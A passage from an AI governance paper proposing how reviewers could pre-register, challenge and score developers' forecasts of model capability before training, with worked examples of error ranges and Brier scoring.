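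A developer could limit this by registering its forecast with a reviewer before training begins. It would register the predicted score, the range, the threshold, the cut-off and the costs used to set it, and the assumptions about post-training. The developer could no longer move the threshold or widen the range after seeing the result. The dates the EU's code already requires would be a natural starting point.

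The reviewer could also compare the stated range with the company's past errors. Suppose the last five forecasts were off by 4, 9, 11, 14 and 16 points. These errors imply a standard deviation of about 11.6, so the reviewer should ask why the company now claims 8. But with only five errors, the reviewer can't prove that 8 is wrong. If the errors come from a normal distribution centred on zero, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from about 7 to 28. It therefore matters a lot who has the burden of proof. If it falls on the company, as in a safety case, the company has to justify the narrow range.

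Buhl and colleagues suggest that one part of a company should write its safety case and another should review it, and that an outside group could write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. An outside group could also review a forecast by making the best case for a high score. In nuclear energy, regulators often comment on early drafts of a safety case. But most of the people who know enough about a planned model to challenge its forecast work for the company training it, so independent reviewers may be hard to find.

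A reviewer could also score the forecasts. Under the Brier score, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model crosses the capability threshold and 0 if it doesn't. A developer that believes the chance is 25% expects a penalty of 0.188 if it reports 25%, 0.210 if it reports 10%, and 0.250 if it reports 50%. Honest reporting gives the best expected score, so a developer can't escape blame by always forecasting high. But lowering the forecast from 25% to 10% raises the expected penalty by only 0.022 and saves the company from paying for the safeguards. Scoring would be too weak to remove that incentive unless the reviewer could also delay the training run.
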